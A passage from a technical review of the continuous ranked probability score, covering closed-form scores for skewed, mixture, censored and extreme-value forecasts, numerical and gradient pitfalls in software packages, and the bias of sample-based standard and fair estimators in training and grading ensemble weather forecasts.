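scoringrules and Donner, Cattaneo and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Assimilation Transformer Probabilistic Weather Analysis from Sparse Station Observations*, both call μ the location and σ the scale. Those names are right for log y. For y itself, exp(μ) is the scale and σ is a shape parameter that controls the skew. Suppose two wind forecasts have σ = 0.5 and medians of 1 and 10 metres per second, and in each case the wind equals the median. Both have z = 0, so σ·g(z) would give them the same score, but the true scores are 0.12 and 1.21 metres per second. Applying the Gaussian formula to log y is also legitimate, but that loss grades relative errors instead of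 errors in metres per second.

LeDuc (2026), in *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution*, derives the first closed-form score for a flexible family of distributions over positive values. Two special cases, the Singh-Maddala and Dagum distributions, are used to model income.

### Mixtures

A forecaster may expect one of two situations, for instance that a cold front arrives before noon or after it. A mixture of K Gaussians, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, can represent this. Its score follows from the distance-minus-spread form. Let

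A(μ, σ²) = μ(2Φ(μ/σ) − 1) + 2σφ(μ/σ),

the average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The difference between a draw from component i and a draw from component j is Gaussian too, so

CRPS = Σᵢ wᵢ A(y − μᵢ, σᵢ²) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ A(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²).

For example, a mixture gives equal weight to two Gaussians centred at 16 °C and 22 °C, both with σ = 1. If 22 °C occurs, the first sum is 3.40, the second part is 1.78 and the score is 1.62. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture scores 1.80. If 19 °C occurs, midway between the two centres, the mixture scores 1.22 and the single Gaussian 0.74.

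The double sum has K² terms, so it is fast to compute for ten components but slow for thousands. Bayesian forecasts can have that many, because each simulated set of model parameters contributes its own Gaussian. Jordan and colleagues build one from 20,000 parameter draws to forecast US economic growth, and the double sum then has 400 million terms. The manual for their R package, *Scoring Rules for Parametric and Simulated Distribution Forecasts* (Jordan, Krueger and colleagues), describes numerical integration as a much faster alternative when there are many components.

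Mixing different families can leave the score without a closed form. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) gives the example of a truncated normal mixed with a truncated log-normal. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) reports the same problem for its mixture and combination models. The average distance to the observation is still a weighted sum of known expressions, but the spread term is an obstacle because it depends on the average distance between draws from the two different families.

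### Wind, rain and extremes

A Gaussian forecast of wind speed or rainfall gives some probability to negative values. Truncation removes the probability below zero and rescales the rest to total 1, which suits wind speed. Censoring moves the probability below zero to exactly zero, which suits rainfall because many days are dry.

The censored score is easy to derive from the integral. Below zero, the censored forecast and the step at the observation are both 0, so the gap vanishes. Above zero, nothing has changed. The score is the ordinary Gaussian score minus the area that F² used to contribute below zero. With a = −μ/σ, that area is

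σ[aΦ(a)² + 2Φ(a)φ(a) − Φ(√2·a)/√π].

A Gaussian rain forecast with μ = 1 mm and σ = 2 mm, censored at zero, gives a 31% chance of a dry day. If the day is dry, the uncensored Gaussian score is 0.66 mm. Subtracting the area under the squared Gaussian CDF below zero, 0.07 mm, gives the censored score of 0.59 mm.

Censoring also changes the slopes. The slope for μ becomes 1 − 2Φ(z) + Φ(a)². On a dry day z equals a, so the slope simplifies to (1 − p₀)², where p₀ = Φ(a) is the forecast probability of no rain. The slope is 0.48 in the example, but it would be only 0.01 if the forecast had already given a 90% chance of a dry day. Dry days therefore change the model very little when it already gives them a high probability.

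For the truncated Gaussian, let p = Φ(μ/σ) be the probability that the original Gaussian is positive. Then

CRPS = (σ/p²)[zp(2Φ(z) + p − 2) + 2pφ(z) − Φ(√2·μ/σ)/√π].

Because the limit stays at zero while μ and σ change, both scores depend on μ/σ as well as on z. They therefore no longer have the form σ·g(z) or the slope 1 − 2F(z).

Jordan and colleagues use censored distributions for three-day rainfall totals in Innsbruck, forecast from an 11-member ensemble five to eight days ahead. They model the square root of the amount and fit the coefficients by maximum likelihood. On data from 2005 onwards, the mean CRPS is 0.875 for the censored logistic, 0.876 for the Gaussian and 0.875 for Student's t, against 1.321 for the raw ensemble. On these data, correcting the ensemble improved the score far more than switching among the three families did.

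Rain models also use skewed distributions. *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (2015) uses a gamma distribution that its authors move to the left and then censor at zero, with a closed form that Scheuerer and Hamill had derived. Donner and colleagues instead give dry hours their own probability. Let q be the chance of rain, and let the amount be log-normal with mean M = exp(μ + σ²/2) if it rains. Splitting both average distances into wet and dry cases gives

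CRPS = (1 − q)y + q·CRPS_LN − 2q(1 − q)M(1 − Φ(σ/√2)),

where CRPS_LN is the log-normal score above. They train a neural network with this loss to predict hourly rain between weather stations.

For the strongest gust of a day or the heaviest downpour of a year, forecasters often use the generalised extreme value distribution, which has F(t) = exp(−(1 + ξt)^(−1/ξ)). The shape ξ controls the upper tail. For a fixed ξ below 1, it is a location-scale family and the recipe applies:

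- E[X] = (Γ(1 − ξ) − 1)/ξ
- m(z) = (Γᵤ(1 − ξ, −log F(z)) − F(z))/ξ
- ½E|X − X′| = (2^ξ − 1)Γ(1 − ξ)/ξ

Here Γᵤ is the upper incomplete gamma function, the part of the gamma integral above its second argument.

Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, censored this distribution at zero to forecast six-hour rainfall across Germany. He notes that fitting requires so many evaluations of the score that numerical integration could make it intractable, whereas the closed form is fast even on large training sets. He refitted the model every day on the preceding 30 days, starting from the previous day's parameters. Stopping the optimiser after one iteration gave smoother parameters and slightly better forecasts than running it to convergence, so a model can overfit even when its loss is computed exactly.

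### Rounding, overflow and a scale of zero

A network's raw output s can be any number, but σ must be positive. One solution is to predict log σ, as Jordan and colleagues do for the Innsbruck rain, but σ then grows exponentially with s. Another common solution is the softplus function, σ = log(1 + exp(s)), which avoids this growth because it is nearly linear for large s.

Computing softplus directly as log(1 + exp(s)) fails for very negative s. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(s) rounds to 1 once s is below about −17, so σ becomes exactly 0. The true score of such a forecast is the absolute error, but the program divides by zero, which makes z infinite, and then multiplies z by zero. The result is "not a number", which spreads through the gradient to every parameter. Numerical libraries have a function, usually named log1p, that computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x. Adding a small minimum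 to σ, chosen relative to the units of the data, removes the remaining risk of dividing by zero.

The logistic score has a similar weakness. If z = −100, the correct value is 99. A program that first computes F(z) needs exp(100), which exceeds the largest 32-bit number. F comes out as 0 and the score as infinity. The equivalent form

g(z) = |z| + 2 log(1 + exp(−|z|)) − 1

never raises e to a positive power, so it cannot overflow there. Values such as z = −100 do occur early in training, when a badly placed forecast may also be narrow.

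The formula for the truncated Gaussian can fail when the forecast's location μ is far below zero. The formula divides by p², and if the code computes p as 1 − Φ(−μ/σ), the result rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic once μ is about 5.4σ below zero. Computing p directly as Φ(μ/σ) allows a lower μ, but p² still eventually becomes too small to represent. Keeping μ/σ above a chosen minimum is safer.

The extreme value formula breaks down around ξ = 0, although the distribution changes smoothly there. At ξ = 10⁻⁶, the numerator Γ(1 − ξ) − 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or about five rounding steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding alone can put the mean, which should be 0.577, off by 10%. A separate formula exists for ξ = 0, but using it only at exactly zero does not fix the error at nearby values. Scheuerer chooses a small ε, computes the score at −ε and +ε, and interpolates linearly between them for any ξ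 in that range.

### The missing gradient of Student's t

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, computes gradients by recording each operation in a calculation and applying the chain rule backwards, so it can't differentiate through operations it hasn't recorded. torch_crps (2026), an add-on that computes the CRPS in PyTorch, takes the t distribution's cumulative function F from SciPy, a separate numerical library. According to a comment in the January 2026 code, this step "breaks differentiability".

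The program does not stop with an error, because the rest of the formula still carries a gradient. PyTorch simply treats F(z) as a constant. The correct derivative of g is 2F(z) − 1, but with F held constant the term 2zf(z) is missing and the program obtains

2F(z) − 1 − 2zf(z).

At ν = 2, this equals (2F(z) − 1)³, the cube of the correct value, 2F(z) − 1. The pull on μ is therefore 0.04 instead of 0.33 at z = 0.5, and 0.39 instead of 0.73 at z = 1.5. It is in the right direction, but moderate errors have almost no effect on the model.

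The effect on σ is worse. The faulty slope exceeds the correct one by 2z²f(z), which is never negative, so training makes the forecasts too narrow. If the data follow a t distribution with ν = 2 and the model already has the right μ, the faulty slope averages to zero when σ is about a third of its true value. This route is unsuitable for training, but it is fine for grading forecasts because the reported loss is still the correct CRPS. For the same reason, a single evaluation does not reveal the fault.

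The repair for μ and σ is simple, because the exact slopes need only the value of F and not its derivative. They are 1 − 2F(z) for μ, and for σ

2f(z)(ν + z²)/(ν − 1) − ½E|X − X′|.

A programmer can supply both to PyTorch as a custom gradient. If ν = 2 is acceptable, the square-root formula does not use F.

Learning ν is harder because the derivative of F with respect to ν has no simple expression. The SciPy route leaves this derivative out, and the gradient functions in the R package cover only location and scale. One can approximate the derivative of the score by evaluating the score at ν + h and ν − h for a small h and dividing the difference by 2h, which takes two extra evaluations per forecast. Another option is to train with a few fixed values of ν and choose among them on held-out data.

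### Misprints, and how to catch them

A formula copied from a published source still needs to be checked. If the Gaussian formula of Villez were used as a training loss, the doubled constant described earlier would make the slope for σ equal to 2φ(z) − 2/√π. This is negative for every z, so training would keep widening the forecast without limit. The slope for μ would still be correct, so a test of that slope alone would miss the error.

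The same report's simplified formula for Gaussian mixtures repeats the doubled constant and also omits the squared weights wᵢ². For the two-component temperature forecast above, it gives −0.36 instead of 1.62. The general double sum, a few lines earlier in the report, is correct.

Package documentation also contains misprints. The scoringrules entry for the truncated t distribution omits the square on B(½, ν/2). With ν = 2 and no truncation, this doubles the constant and changes the score at the centre from 0.30 to −0.81. Another scoringrules page, *Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, has a wrong sign in the extreme value formula. For ξ = 0.1 and y = 0.3, the printed formula gives −18.7, but the page's example output is 0.2925, which agrees with the correct formula. The error therefore seems to be in the text and not in the code.

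All these misprints can produce negative scores, which give them away, but a smaller slip could leave every score positive. The most reliable test is numerical integration of the definition. It should run separately below and above the observation, because the squared gap jumps there:

CRPS = ∫ F(x)² dx over x < y, plus ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx over x > y.

The test uses only F, so a mistake in the formula's partial mean or spread term does not affect it. It should cover both tails, observations near the centre, and several values of μ, σ and any shape parameter. Testing only μ = 0 and σ = 1 would not detect a missing factor of σ. The R manual's examples compare exact scores with those of 10,000 random draws. This comparison catches large errors, but sampling noise hides small ones.

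Gradients need a separate test, because the t distribution in torch_crps would pass every test of its score values despite the fault in its gradients. The fault would show up if μ, σ and each shape parameter were changed slightly and the change in the score were compared with the gradient the program computes.

### What the packages cover

The R package scoringRules has the widest documented coverage. Version 1.1.3, built in July 2026, includes every family in the table above, Gaussian mixtures, and the gamma, beta, log-normal and extreme value distributions. It also handles count distributions such as the Poisson, and truncated and censored versions of the Gaussian, logistic and t distributions. Jordan and colleagues supply gradients for the Gaussian, logistic and t families, including their truncated and censored versions. For the others, a general optimiser can approximate the gradients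 numerically, which is practical for a regression with a few coefficients.

The Python package scoringrules offers nearly the same list. By default it computes with Numba or NumPy, which do not record gradients, so the resulting score cannot be used on its own to train a neural network. torch_crps works inside PyTorch but has exact formulas only for the Gaussian and Student's t. For any other distribution, it raises an error with a suggestion to use numerical integration or samples.

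The logistic and Laplace formulas each fit on one line, and PyTorch can differentiate every operation in them. It can also differentiate the log-normal and censored Gaussian formulas, which use only Φ, φ, logarithms and exponentials. The gamma, beta and extreme value formulas depend on incomplete gamma or beta functions, which take the shape parameter as an argument. A programmer who wants a network to learn the shape parameter should first check that the library can differentiate these functions with respect to it.

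## What error and cost come with estimating the score from samples?

Many forecasts have no formula for the distribution F. For example, running a physical simulation of the atmosphere ten times gives only ten possible temperatures. Some known distributions also have no closed-form score. In both cases, one can estimate the score from M draws x₁, …, x_M, such as the members of a weather ensemble. The two common estimators differ only in one divisor, which determines whether a model trained on a few samples learns the right width.

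### Two estimators and their arithmetic

Both replace the expectations in the distance-minus-spread form with averages over the samples:

standard = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

fair = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The standard estimator is the CRPS of a step distribution that puts probability 1/M on each sample. Its double sum has M² terms, but M of them compare a sample with itself and are zero. The fair estimator divides the sum by M(M − 1), the number of comparisons between different samples.

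Suppose a forecaster draws 17, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C from the Gaussian with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 23 °C. The average distance from the draws to the observation is 3.2. The distances within the ten distinct pairs of draws add up to 24, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 48. The standard estimate is 3.2 − 48/50 = 2.24 and the fair estimate is 3.2 − 48/40 = 2.00, while the exact score is 1.99. Another five draws would give different estimates, and the fair estimate would not always be closer to the exact score.

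Computed as written, the pair term takes about M²/2 subtractions, or 499,500 for 1,000 samples. Sorting the samples first avoids most of that work. The i-th smallest value is the larger member of i − 1 pairs and the smaller member of M − i pairs, so the distances over all distinct pairs add up to

Σᵢ (2i − M − 1) x₍ᵢ₎,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest sample. In the example the factors are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the sum is again 24. Sorting takes on the order of M log M steps, about 10,000 for 1,000 samples, and the sum itself takes only M. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent sorted formula in their R package, and scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* lists sorted versions of both estimators.

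With small ensembles, comparing members in pairs is rarely the largest part of the computation. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) trains a weather model with 16 members per case at first. That makes only 120 pairs for each predicted value, but the network has to produce 16 forecasts of the whole atmosphere.

### Where the bias comes from

If the samples are independent draws from the forecast, each genuine comparison has expectation E|X − X′|. The expected pair term of the standard estimator is therefore

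M(M − 1)/(2M²) · E|X − X′| = ½(1 − 1/M) E|X − X′|.

It should have been ½E|X − X′|. The estimator subtracts too little, so on average it exceeds the exact score by

E|X − X′|/(2M).

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derive this expression in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*. It depends only on the spread of the forecast and the number of members, and they point out that it does not involve the observations.

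When the forecast is correct, Y is another draw from the same distribution, so E|X − Y| = E|X − X′| and the exact expected score is ½E|X − X′|. The bias is then 1/M of that score. For the temperature forecast, the unavoidable score of 1.13 °C becomes 1.35 °C with five members, 1.24 °C with ten and 1.15 °C with fifty. If a weather centre enlarged its ensemble from ten members to fifty, its average score would fall by 7% even if its model did not improve.

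Ferro and colleagues also show how to correct for the number of members. If D is the average distance between distinct members, subtracting D(K − M)/(2KM) from the standard estimate for M members gives an unbiased estimate of what K members would have scored. As K grows without limit, the correction approaches D/(2M), which gives the fair estimator. In the example, D is 2.4, so the fair estimate is 2.24 − 2.4/10 = 2.00.

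Whether the difference counts as an error depends on what one wants to grade. Someone who has to act on ten simulated temperatures has only those ten, and the standard estimator gives the exact score of the step distribution they form. This is why scoringrules uses it by default. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also evaluates its forecasts with the standard estimator, partly because it better reflects the forecasts users would receive, and adds that the difference is small with around 50 members. The bias is an error when the samples stand in for a distribution that the forecaster wants to judge or fit, as they nearly always do in training.

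### How the bias makes a model overconfident

Suppose the truth is the standard Gaussian N(0, 1), and a model issues N(0, σ²) and has to learn σ. The difference X − Y has variance 1 + σ², and X − X′ has variance 2σ². As before, the mean absolute value of each is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. With c = 1 − 1/M, the expected standard estimate is therefore

[√2 · √(1 + σ²) − cσ]/√π.

Setting its slope with respect to σ to zero gives √2·σ/√(1 + σ²) = c, and hence

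σ² = c²/(2 − c²).

The correct width is σ = 1, which requires c = 1 and so infinitely many samples. The table shows the widths that the standard estimator yields instead. The third column applies them to a temperature whose true standard deviation is 2 °C. The fourth gives the share of observations that would fall inside the model's 90% interval, and the last compares the model's exact expected CRPS with that of the correct forecast.

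| Samples M | Learned σ | If the true σ is 2 °C | Inside the 90% interval | Exact CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 °C | 47% | 13% worse |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.37 °C | 74% | 2.9% worse |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.65 °C | 83% | 0.8% worse |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.96 °C | 89% | 0.01% worse |

For large M, the learned width is too small by a fraction of about 2/M. More training data does not correct this, because the learned widths minimise the expected loss, which the average loss approaches as the record grows. For M = 5, the pair term has an effective weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which produces the forecast described earlier that is 31% too narrow.

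The last two columns show that checking the average score alone would probably not reveal the fault. With ten samples, the exact score is less than 1% from its optimum, yet 17% of observations fall outside an interval that should exclude only 10%. Counting how often the intervals contain the observation would reveal the fault.

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, plots the same Gaussian case and reports best widths of 0.38, 0.63 and 0.79 for two, four and eight members, which agree with the formula. He also gives a simpler example, in which an event has probability 1/4 and a forecaster may answer only yes or no. Her expected Brier score is 3/8 if she draws her answer at random with the correct probability, but 1/4 if she always answers no. The random draw adds scatter to the uncertainty of the event, and she can avoid that scatter by answering as if she were certain. The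 CRPS with one sample behaves the same way because the pair term vanishes and leaves the absolute error, which is lowest on average when every draw equals the median.

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value, taken over both the random members and the observation, is best when the members come from the true distribution. In other words, the score is proper for the distribution that generates the members. The fair estimator is fair because its expectation over the members is the exact CRPS. In the Gaussian example, it makes c equal to 1 for every M ≥ 2, so the learned σ is 1. No useful fair score exists for a single member, and the estimator's formula divides by zero when M = 1.

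The choice also arises outside meteorology. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trains language models to predict numbers and computes the reward from the standard estimator over K sampled answers. The paper notes in an appendix that this estimator understates the spread by a factor of (K − 1)/K and calls the effect slight. In the Gaussian example, the effect is slight with 100 samples but not with four or five.

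The correction often changes little when the score is used to grade forecasts rather than train them. Ferro compares seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. Their standard scores are 51 and 42 mm per month, and their fair scores are 49 and 39, with standard errors of 6.5 to 8.8. The forecasts rank the same under both estimators, and the sampling uncertainty is much larger than the bias.

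### How noisy a single estimate is

A single unbiased estimate can still be far from the exact score. Zamo and Naveau (2018) measured this error in simulations where the exact score was known, with both the forecast and the observations following a standard Gaussian. They first fixed the observation at −0.084, where the closed form gives 0.237, then drew 1,000 ensembles of each size and compared both estimators with that value.

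The median error of fair estimates was more than 10% of the true score with fewer than 50 ensemble members, about 7% with 100, and about 4% with 300. Errors near 10% still occurred with several hundred members. For the temperature forecast with σ = 2 °C, a 7% error on a score of 0.47 °C is about 0.03 °C.

Zamo and Naveau call this drop in error, from 7% to about 4%, a poor return on the extra members. It matches the usual square-root law, by which tripling the sample size should divide the error by √3 ≈ 1.7. By the same law, reducing the typical error to 1% would take between 4,000 and 5,000 samples for a single forecast, whereas the closed form needs only one evaluation of Φ and φ.

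They also write that the fair estimator becomes unbiased only above about 20 members, but the derivation above shows that it is unbiased for any ensemble of two or more. Their plots show the range of the errors, not the mean. The errors of small ensembles are skewed, so their median differs from their mean, which probably explains the mistaken impression of bias.

Score estimates are far more accurate when averaged over many forecasts. In a second experiment, Zamo and Naveau let the observation vary and averaged the scores of up to 1,000 cases, with ensembles of 10 to 300 members. With ten members, the standard estimator's average settled after about 300 cases, but at too high a value. The fair estimator's average came close to the exact value even with small ensembles and few cases. They found the same behaviour for the other distributions they tried and when the forecast was wrong.

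Bias in the estimated score shifts the optimum because it has the same sign in every case. Random errors partly cancel over the thousands of cases and steps that training averages, so they can slow training but do not shift the optimum.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Zamo and Naveau computed the average score of the 21-member Canadian ensemble's wind-speed forecasts at one grid point in France over 2011. The standard estimator gave about 0.75 metres per second and the fair one about 0.70. This 7% difference is large enough to matter when comparing a forecast that has an exact score with one that has only an estimated score.

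### Evenly spaced quantiles instead of random draws

Random draws are not the only way to represent a distribution by M numbers. If one can compute its quantiles, one can take those at the levels

(i − 0.5)/M, for i = 1, …, M,

and insert them into the standard estimator. For M = 5 the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For the temperature forecast the five quantiles are 17.44, 18.95, 20.00, 21.05 and 22.56 °C. If 23 °C occurs, the estimate is 2.01 °C, against an exact score of 1.99 °C. Ten quantiles give 1.99 °C.

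In Zamo and Naveau's simulations, a few tens of these quantiles gave a more accurate score than several hundred values chosen in any of the other ways they tested. The half-step in the levels is important because it makes the step distribution lie sometimes above the true curve and sometimes below it, whereas with levels i/M it would always lie on one side.

The fair estimator is unsuitable for fixed quantiles because it corrects for the scatter of random draws, which fixed quantiles don't have. On the five quantiles above, it gives 1.76 °C, which is 11% too low.

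Quantile points also avoid the overconfidence that random samples cause in training. The standard estimator can be rewritten as

(2/M) Σᵢ (pinball loss of x₍ᵢ₎ at level (i − 0.5)/M),

using the pinball loss introduced with the definition of the score. The expected pinball loss at a given level is lowest at the true quantile of that level. The expected total is therefore lowest when the M points are the true quantiles, a result that Ferro credits to Bröcker (2012). If a model issues a Gaussian and the program scores its quantiles at these levels, the correct μ and σ minimise the expected loss, even with M = 2. Random draws from the correct Gaussian do not sit at those positions, and a narrower forecast reduces the average penalty for their scatter.

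This method suits a distribution whose score has no closed form but whose quantiles are available, such as some of the mixtures mentioned earlier. Finding the quantiles may take a numerical search, because a mixture's F usually has no explicit inverse. A model that can only produce random draws does not supply quantiles.

Reducing an ensemble to quantiles can also distort a comparison. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member benchmark. Because its members do not satisfy the fair estimator's assumptions, the study reduces the 200 members to ten quantiles and scores both sets with the standard estimator. For a correct Gaussian forecast, that estimator gives a score 10% above the exact value on average with ten random members, but only 0.7% above it with ten exact quantiles at the levels (i − 0.5)/M.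 The larger ensemble therefore keeps most of the advantage that the reduction should have removed.

Some statistical methods produce quantiles directly, but only at a limited set of levels, and they repeat values when a user requests more. Zamo and Naveau asked one such method for 1,002 quantiles of the calibrated Canadian forecasts and received about a hundred different values on average. They advise against scoring individual forecasts with fewer than about 30 distinct quantiles. Above that number, linear interpolation between the distinct values restores most of the accuracy.

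### The free member and the almost fair score

The fair estimator has a weakness that its formula hides. Rewriting it as an average over pairs brings it out. For two members a and b, the fair estimate is

½(|a − y| + |b − y| − |a − b|).

For two members, a and b, the fair estimate of the score is zero whenever the observation lies between them. Otherwise it is the distance from the observation to the nearer member. For more than two members, the fair estimate is the average of the two-member estimates over all pairs.

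Suppose that four of five members equal the observation, 23 °C, and the fifth is 5 °C. Every pair contains at least one member at 23 °C, so every pair contributes zero and the fair estimate is 0, a perfect score. It would still be 0 if the fifth member were −40 °C, so minimizing this loss does not move that member toward the observation. With the fifth member at 5 °C, the standard estimate is 0.72, and it would fall if that member moved closer to 23 °C.

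Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe this degeneracy in *AIFS-CRPS*. Exact ties should almost never happen with continuous values, but neural networks often train in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, and rounding makes ties more likely. In the common half-precision format, numbers around 23 are 1/64 apart. If there are only two members and one ties with the observation, the score no longer depends on the other.

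Their remedy is a blend that they call the almost fair score:

almost fair = α · fair + (1 − α) · standard, with α close to 1.

This is the fair estimator with its pair term multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. They use α = 0.95. In the example above, the stray member at 5 °C now adds 0.036 to the score, and this penalty grows by 0.002 for each degree of distance from the observation. The resulting pull on the member is weak, but it is always toward the observation.

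The blend brings back a little of the bias. In the Gaussian example, c becomes 1 − (1 − α)/M, which is the standard estimator's value with M/(1 − α) members. With α = 0.95, the blend has the same bias with two members as the standard estimator has with 40, and the same bias with four as the standard estimator has with 80. The learned σ is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four, compared with 0.38 and 0.63 for the standard estimator. Lang and colleagues train with these two ensemble sizes, so the blend removes nearly all of the bias in their case.

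They also rearrange the calculation to protect it from rounding. Instead of subtracting one large sum from another, the program adds up the pair terms

|xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − (1 − ε)|xⱼ − xₖ|,

none of which can be negative, because the direct distance between two members is never longer than the detour through the observation. The setting has lasted: Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, still use α = 0.95 for their baseline.

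### When the members depend on one another

The fair estimator is unbiased when the draws are independent. If the ensemble members influence one another, the average distance between two of them no longer equals E|X − X′| for independent draws from the forecast distribution, and the correction can do harm.

Ferro examined whether other scores could be fair when ensemble members are dependent. For yes-or-no events, he found a modified correction that works if the members all have the same known correlation. For another form of dependence, he proved that no useful fair score exists. The correlation is rarely known, and estimating it from the ensemble under evaluation makes the score unfair. He adds that treating the members of a physical weather ensemble as a random sample is often a good approximation, because the atmosphere's chaos soon obscures how the starting conditions were chosen.

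Dependence can also enter later, when a program corrects the finished forecasts. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies methods that adjust each member in the light of the others. The simplest replaces each member x with

a + b·x̄ + c·(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. (This c is a stretching factor, unrelated to the c above.) All the corrected members now share x̄.

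Roberts analyses the case where the original forecasts are already reliable. The ensemble members and the observation share a predictable signal with variance 1, and each has independent noise with variance 1. The best correction leaves the forecasts unchanged, with a = 0 and b = c = 1, but minimising the expected fair score gives different values.

| Members used for fitting | b | c | Spread relative to error of the mean | Expected fair score |
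|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.564 |

With three members, the fair score appears to improve by 21%, but the forecast becomes more than twice as wide as it should be. The same coefficients applied to a very large ensemble would give an exact expected CRPS of 0.73, which is 29% worse than before the correction. With two members there is no optimum, because widening the forecast further always lowers the expected score.

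Subtracting x̄ causes this. Stretching the deviations by c multiplies the distance between two members by c, but it increases the distance from a member to the observation by less, because x̄ contains part of each member's own noise and subtracting it removes that part before the stretching. For three members, the variance of a deviation x − x̄ is only two thirds of the noise variance. The credit for spread therefore grows faster than the penalty for distance.

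Returning to the standard estimator does not solve the problem. With three members, it gives c = 0.97 and b = 0.75. The spread then matches the error of the ensemble mean, but over many cases the total variance of the forecasts is 31% lower than that of the observations. Roberts considers this an acceptable compromise only when the weather is fairly predictable and no better method is available.

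He then tested a neural network in which the members exchange information through attention, which updates each member with a weighted combination of the others. The network corrected ECMWF's forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead. He trained it with the fair estimator on forecasts for 1959–2017 and checked it on 2021–2023. With nine training members, the spread was about 20% larger than the error of the ensemble mean. With three, the spread was 2.8 times the error, and both were an order of magnitude larger than in the raw forecasts.

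By the fair score, the network seemed to improve nine-member forecasts significantly in weeks two to six, with each model's average climate removed. But on 100-member forecasts from the same weather model, the results looked worse than the uncorrected forecasts. The 100-member test covered only 24 start dates, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the Gaussian calculation predicts this change from better to worse.

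The network in Roberts's alternative processes each member separately and applies attention across the weeks of that member's forecast, so the members stay independent given the starting conditions. The spread of its forecasts closely matched their error whether he trained it with three members or nine, and its effect on the score was almost the same for 9-member and 100-member forecasts. Most of the gain came from removing systematic temperature errors. With those errors excluded, the network improved the score little and made the first week slightly worse.

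## How much does training gain when the formula replaces samples?

The gain depends mainly on how much computation each draw takes. For a neural network whose forecasts had to obey exact constraints, training with 100 samples per step took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long as training with the formula. In a study of Dutch wind forecasts, models trained with the formula and models trained on samples were almost equally accurate. The formula also removes the noise that sampling adds to the gradient, which matters most when only a few samples are practical.

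### Cheap draws and expensive draws

A network that predicts a Gaussian computes μ and σ in a single pass. To get M draws, the program takes M standard Gaussian random numbers ε₁, …, ε_M and sets

xᵢ = μ + σεᵢ.

Each draw takes one random number, one multiplication and one addition, which is very little computation compared with a pass through the network. Replacing 100 draws with the formula therefore saves almost no time for a single temperature. Donner and colleagues train their weather transformer and its learned baselines with closed-form scores, but sampling from the predicted distributions would not have required more network passes.

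Memory can become a problem even when draws take little compute, because the program has to keep intermediate results until it has computed the gradient. A forecast of one million values with 100 draws each contains 100 million numbers, so every intermediate result of that size takes 400 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. *CLOVER* (2023), which forecasts related time series that must add up, cites limited GPU memory as a reason to use fewer samples.

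Sampling takes a lot of computation when each draw needs its own network pass, as in weather models that produce one complete forecast at a time and vary it with random noise inside the network. *U-Cast* (2026) notes that computation and memory then grow in proportion to the number of draws, M. It therefore trains first on the absolute error of a single forecast and switches to the CRPS with two members only for a final stage. Each step of that stage takes twice as much computation, but the stage accounts for only 15% of the training budget.

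Bonev and colleagues began training with 16 ensemble members per case and 16 cases per step, and split each forecast across four GPUs. This stage used 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 78 hours, or about 80,000 GPU-hours. The fair estimator had occasionally made training unstable at this stage, so they used the standard estimator and enlarged the ensemble to reduce its bias. In the next stage they switched to the fair estimator with two members.

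The formula cannot replace the samples in these weather models as they are, because their forecast distributions have no known F. Using it would require redesigning the network to output μ and σ.

A draw can also require a lot of computation after the network pass. If a solver has to adjust every draw to satisfy a physical law, 100 draws require 100 solver runs.

### How much noise do samples add to the gradient?

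Sampling makes the gradient noisier, even if drawing the samples takes no compute. The variances below are exact calculations, not measurements from training, for the ideal case where the forecast is a correct Gaussian and the program uses the fair estimator. The slopes for μ and σ have no units, so the results hold for every μ and σ.

Raising μ moves all the draws together and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the slope for μ depends only on the draws' distances to the observation. A draw above the observation moves away from it and contributes +1, while a draw below moves closer and contributes −1. The sampled slope is the average of these M values.

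Write U for Φ(z), the observation's percentile in the forecast. Each sign is −1 with probability U and +1 with probability 1 − U. Its mean is 1 − 2U, which is the exact slope, and its variance is 4U(1 − U). For a correct forecast, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Two variances follow:

- The exact slope 1 − 2U varies from case to case with variance 1/3.
- The average of 4U(1 − U) is 4(1/2 − 1/3) = 2/3, so M independent draws add 2/(3M).

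The total is 1/3 + 2/(3M). The 1/3 comes from the weather, and the formula can't remove it. The 2/(3M) comes only from sampling.

For σ, a draw moves by εᵢ when σ rises by one, so the sampled slope is

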